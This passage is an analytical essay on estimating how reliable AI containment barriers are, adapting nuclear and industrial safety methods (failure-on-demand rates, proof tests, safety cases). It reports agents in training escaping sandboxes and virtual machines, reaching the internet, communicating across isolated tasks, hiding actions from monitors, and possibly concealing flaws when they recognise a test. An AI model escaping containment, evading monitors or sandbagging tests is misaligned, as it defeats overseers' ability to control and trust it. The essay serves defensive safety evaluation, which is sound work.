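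Containment rarely needs figures that extreme for a single barrier, so the 1993 papers support using several barriers of modest, testable strength rather than one with a very high rating. They do rule out some claims, such as a failure rate of 1 in 200 million, which the package service would need in the extreme case. Supporting that claim would take about 600 million trials without a failure.

### Why red-team trials are not independent

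The formula for clean trials assumes that each trial is independent and resembles the attempts the barrier will face in use. Red-team trials, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually meet neither condition. Copies of one model tend to try the same ideas and overlook the same flaws, so the hundredth copy adds much less information than the first.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in similar groups. If each group has m trials, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, the effective number of trials is:

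n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 clean trials, 100 for each of 30 combinations of model version, instructions and tools, and ρ is 0.1. These trials provide as much evidence as about 275 independent trials, so they support a PFD below 0.011, rather than the 0.001 that 3,000 independent trials would support. If the developer instead ran 10 trials for each of 300 combinations, the 3,000 trials would be equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones and would support a PFD below 0.0019. Testing more combinations is therefore a better use of computing power than repeating the same ones. The developer has to guess ρ, however, because it can't be measured from a test without failures.

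The trials also differ from real escape attempts. Red-team agents are told to escape, whereas an agent with an ordinary task may give up sooner or may stumble on something a deliberate attacker would never try. Deliberate attack is probably the harder test per hour, but nobody knows by what factor.

### What a failed search shows

A clean test means that this attacker, with this much time and access, did not get through. How strong this evidence is for the barrier depends on how hard its flaws are to find. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that a sandbox contains a usable flaw. If each trial would have a 1 in 10 chance of finding it, 59 clean trials reduce the probability of a flaw to about 0.01%. If each trial would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability falls only to 4.7%. The testers see the same result in both cases, and a stronger model may easily find the second kind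 of flaw.

The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that if a model looks for flaws in its sandbox during ordinary work and finds none, that is little reassurance, because the next model will be smarter and the search itself shows that something has gone wrong.

Testers can also underestimate the flaws they find, which can make their reports falsely reassuring. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought that attackers could not use them. It later combined them with a different type of weakness to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

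Recording the effort behind each result makes a failed search more informative. In the same account, AISI spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using non-public information that a real attacker would lack. Toward the end, a successful general attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development. This is more useful than recording a "pass", because testers can check in the next round whether an attack takes more or less effort.

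A trial counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July 2026 and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A developer that had counted months with no detected failures as evidence for its barriers would have to correct the count after such findings.

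### Leak tests and proof tests

Industrial operators test their barriers again and again, since a barrier that passed at the start can break later. In a proof test, staff trigger a safety device on purpose to see whether it works. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and the tests are τ years apart, a broken device stays broken for half an interval on average before a test reveals it. When failures are rare, this gives:

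average PFD ≈ λ × τ / 2

A valve that fails once in 10 years and is tested yearly has an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05. Testing it every three months reduces that to 0.0125.

The formula assumes that the test reveals every failure. Suppose the yearly test reveals only 90% of them, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after 10 years. The PFD is then 0.095, of which 0.045 comes from the failures that the test catches and 0.05 from those it misses. Testing more often would not reduce the 0.05 from missed failures.

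Sandbox software doesn't wear out, but its configuration changes, and configuration errors are much like hidden failures in a valve. If someone opens a wrong exception in the perimeter once in 10 years and staff check the rules yearly, the perimeter has an unnoticed hole 5% of the time. An automatic daily check would cut this to about 0.014% for the kinds of error it can recognise. Such a check is one of the cheapest improvements available, though it doesn't address flaws in the design.

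American nuclear plants test a reactor's containment building by pumping in air until it reaches the pressure calculated for the assumed pipe break, then measuring how much leaks out. They test individual seals and valves separately and more often. Because the test measures a leak rate, operators can tell when a building that passes is close to failing, such as one that leaks 0.08% of its air a day against a limit of 0.1%. A sandbox trial gives only success or failure, and the closest equivalent to a leak rate is how long agents need to defeat each layer. If the time to breach the inner layer drops from 20 hours to 8 between two rounds of testing, the developer has reason to worry even though the outer layers held.

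Builders test the strength of a concrete containment, which leak tests don't measure, by raising the pressure once, before the plant starts, to about 15% above the design value. A developer could run a similar overload test by using twice as many copies of the test agents, or giving them twice as much time, as its design basis threat assumes. But an overload test with today's model would not show what a model with a new skill would do, just as neither the leak test nor the strength test covers burning hydrogen.

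### The escape of 20 September 2026

The most informative test of OpenAI's containment so far was unplanned. On 20 September, a month after the company announced its hardened controls, a misconfiguration gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the perimeter breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert 3 minutes later. That was well within the company's targets of 30 minutes for an alert and 30 for a decision. But the model had already reached the internet before the alert, so the monitor failed on demand as a barrier against escape. It may have been a good barrier against whatever the model might have done next, though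 one timely alert out of one is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened and recorded agents cannot change their behaviour to avoid detection. A replay also doesn't test how people respond to an alert, and they let the evaluation continue after the one in June.

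OpenAI later changed the last step of the response and says it can now stop further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. The control is in the infrastructure that runs the models and does not depend on each research task having its own off switch. An agent that has taken over its own virtual machine should therefore find it harder to block the stop.

### OpenAI's red-teaming results

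OpenAI published the results of a large red-teaming campaign on 23 October. It had used its strongest models to attack the restructured training environment and had fixed what they found before the restart. Several barriers failed:

| Barrier | Result |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and hardened virtual machines | Agents got out, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software |
| Boundaries between internal systems | Agents moved from one system to another |
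| Network perimeter | Agents reached the live internet, in some cases through misconfigured services |
| Isolation between tasks | Agents found ways to communicate |
| Monitoring | OpenAI found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors" |

The last result is the main evidence that a barrier held, but it is worded narrowly. It would still be true if agents had found a hidden route that took effort, or an easy route that the monitors could see. A route that takes effort may be good enough for a capable agent with 24 hours. So the result supports giving monitoring some credit as a barrier that attackers found hard to avoid, but it doesn't support a particular PFD.

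For every layer in the example facility's direct route, a similar layer failed. A developer that had rated its sandbox, virtual machine and perimeter at 1 in 20 each would have to withdraw all three ratings after results like these. Patching alone would not restore them. The environment that restarted on 1 October differed from the one the agents had attacked, so earlier clean trials no longer counted toward its rating. OpenAI said in November that it now red-teams the system continuously, which is the right remedy if the testers record failed attempts as carefully as successful ones.

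OpenAI ran the replay and the red-teaming itself, and no outside group appears to have repeated either. The closest thing to an independent check came earlier, when METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

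That review therefore can't confirm how the monitor performed in September or October. It does give a reason to seek confirmation, because outsiders with three weeks of access found a serious gap in the part of the system OpenAI now relies on most. They published only a summary of their 61-page report, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Some secrecy is sensible because the report describes holes in a containment system, but a regulator or insurer would need to see all of it.

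### From test results to a safety case

Test results don't add up to a conclusion by themselves. As on offshore platforms, they have to support a safety case, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a structured, defensible argument. It starts from one claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the example facility, the main claim would be that at most 0.001 agents escape per year:

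| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make at most 141 attempts a year | Review of 10,000 runs | Applies only to the current model |
| The pathway map is complete | Live network configuration; inspection of every cable | A connection that nobody has listed |
| Each barrier fails at most 1 time in 20 | 59 clean trials per barrier | The test agents were too alike |
| The barriers rarely share a flaw | List of shared code, staff and passwords | Nobody has measured the shared fraction |
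| Monitoring stops 9 attempts in 10 | 29 staged attempts, all stopped in time | Staff may have expected a drill |

If the developer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true. More red-teaming would strengthen just one or two rows.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 set out what such a case should contain for frontier training. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for repeated red-teaming of the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and the perimeter, using checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the training run. Testers should also attack every service the model could touch. Using checkpoints keeps the tests up to date as the model gains skill. The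 red-teaming needs its own safety analysis first, because it asks a capable model to break out.

Two other guidelines protect the evidence. One is to store records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them, because a count of clean runs means little if the records could have been changed. The other is to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to block further progress if set thresholds are crossed. An agent that recognises a containment test could hold back a flaw it has found, and the test result would then be the same as for a strong barrier.

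Under the guidelines, an alert also makes the system page someone and pause the run automatically. They cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate case for agents that its employees or customers use. In September OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, in its account of managing risk from training to deployment, OpenAI listed them among the processes it had introduced and said a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

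A December 2025 review of AI developers' safety frameworks scored their containment measures from 0% to 74%, depending on the company, and found little proof that the measures met the companies' own thresholds. The scores predate the incidents of 2026 and the changes that followed, so they are a poor guide to any one company today. The finding about proof is less outdated. OpenAI has since reported far more about how its barriers fail, which is valuable, but a list of repaired flaws doesn't establish how often the repaired barriers would fail.

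### When to rate a barrier again

A safety case goes out of date when the facility or its agents change, so the developer should decide beforehand which events cancel a rating. Until someone retests the barrier, the cautious course is to give it no credit by setting its PFD to 1. In the facility with shared flaws, removing the monitor's credit would put escapes at five times the limit, so the runs would have to stop.

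A stronger model is the clearest reason to retest a barrier, but the developer needs a way to tell whether a new model is stronger. The developer could keep old copies of its barriers with known flaws left in, and test each new checkpoint on them in an isolated environment. If the checkpoint finds those flaws much faster than the model used to set the current rating did, the rating no longer holds. General benchmark scores are a weaker guide, because a model can get better at breaking out without getting much better at anything else.

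A new connection invalidates the ratings of the routes it shortens, even if engineers open it for only a day. They should search the pathway map again and test the new service before any agent can reach it. They should also repeat these checks before loosening the rules later. OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would be. Stating the required ratings now would make that decision less vulnerable to commercial pressure.

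New precursors need more judgement. With 70 attempts a year and a sandbox that fails at random 1 time in 20, the developer should expect three or four breaches a year, so one more would not contradict the rating. But a breach usually means there is a flaw that the next agent can also use, so even after the first one, the developer should halt the runs behind that sandbox until engineers have repaired the flaw and tested the new version. It is more serious if an agent also breaches the virtual machine, since at those ratings both barriers should fail in the same attempt about once in six years.

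Missed response times are the easiest trigger to automate. If responses average 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 15, as in the monitor's rating, about one in six should take 75 minutes or more, and these need no action. Only about one in 740 should take 105 minutes or more. If one does in the first year, the assumed average is probably wrong, and the developer should recalculate the monitor's PFD from its staff's actual response times.
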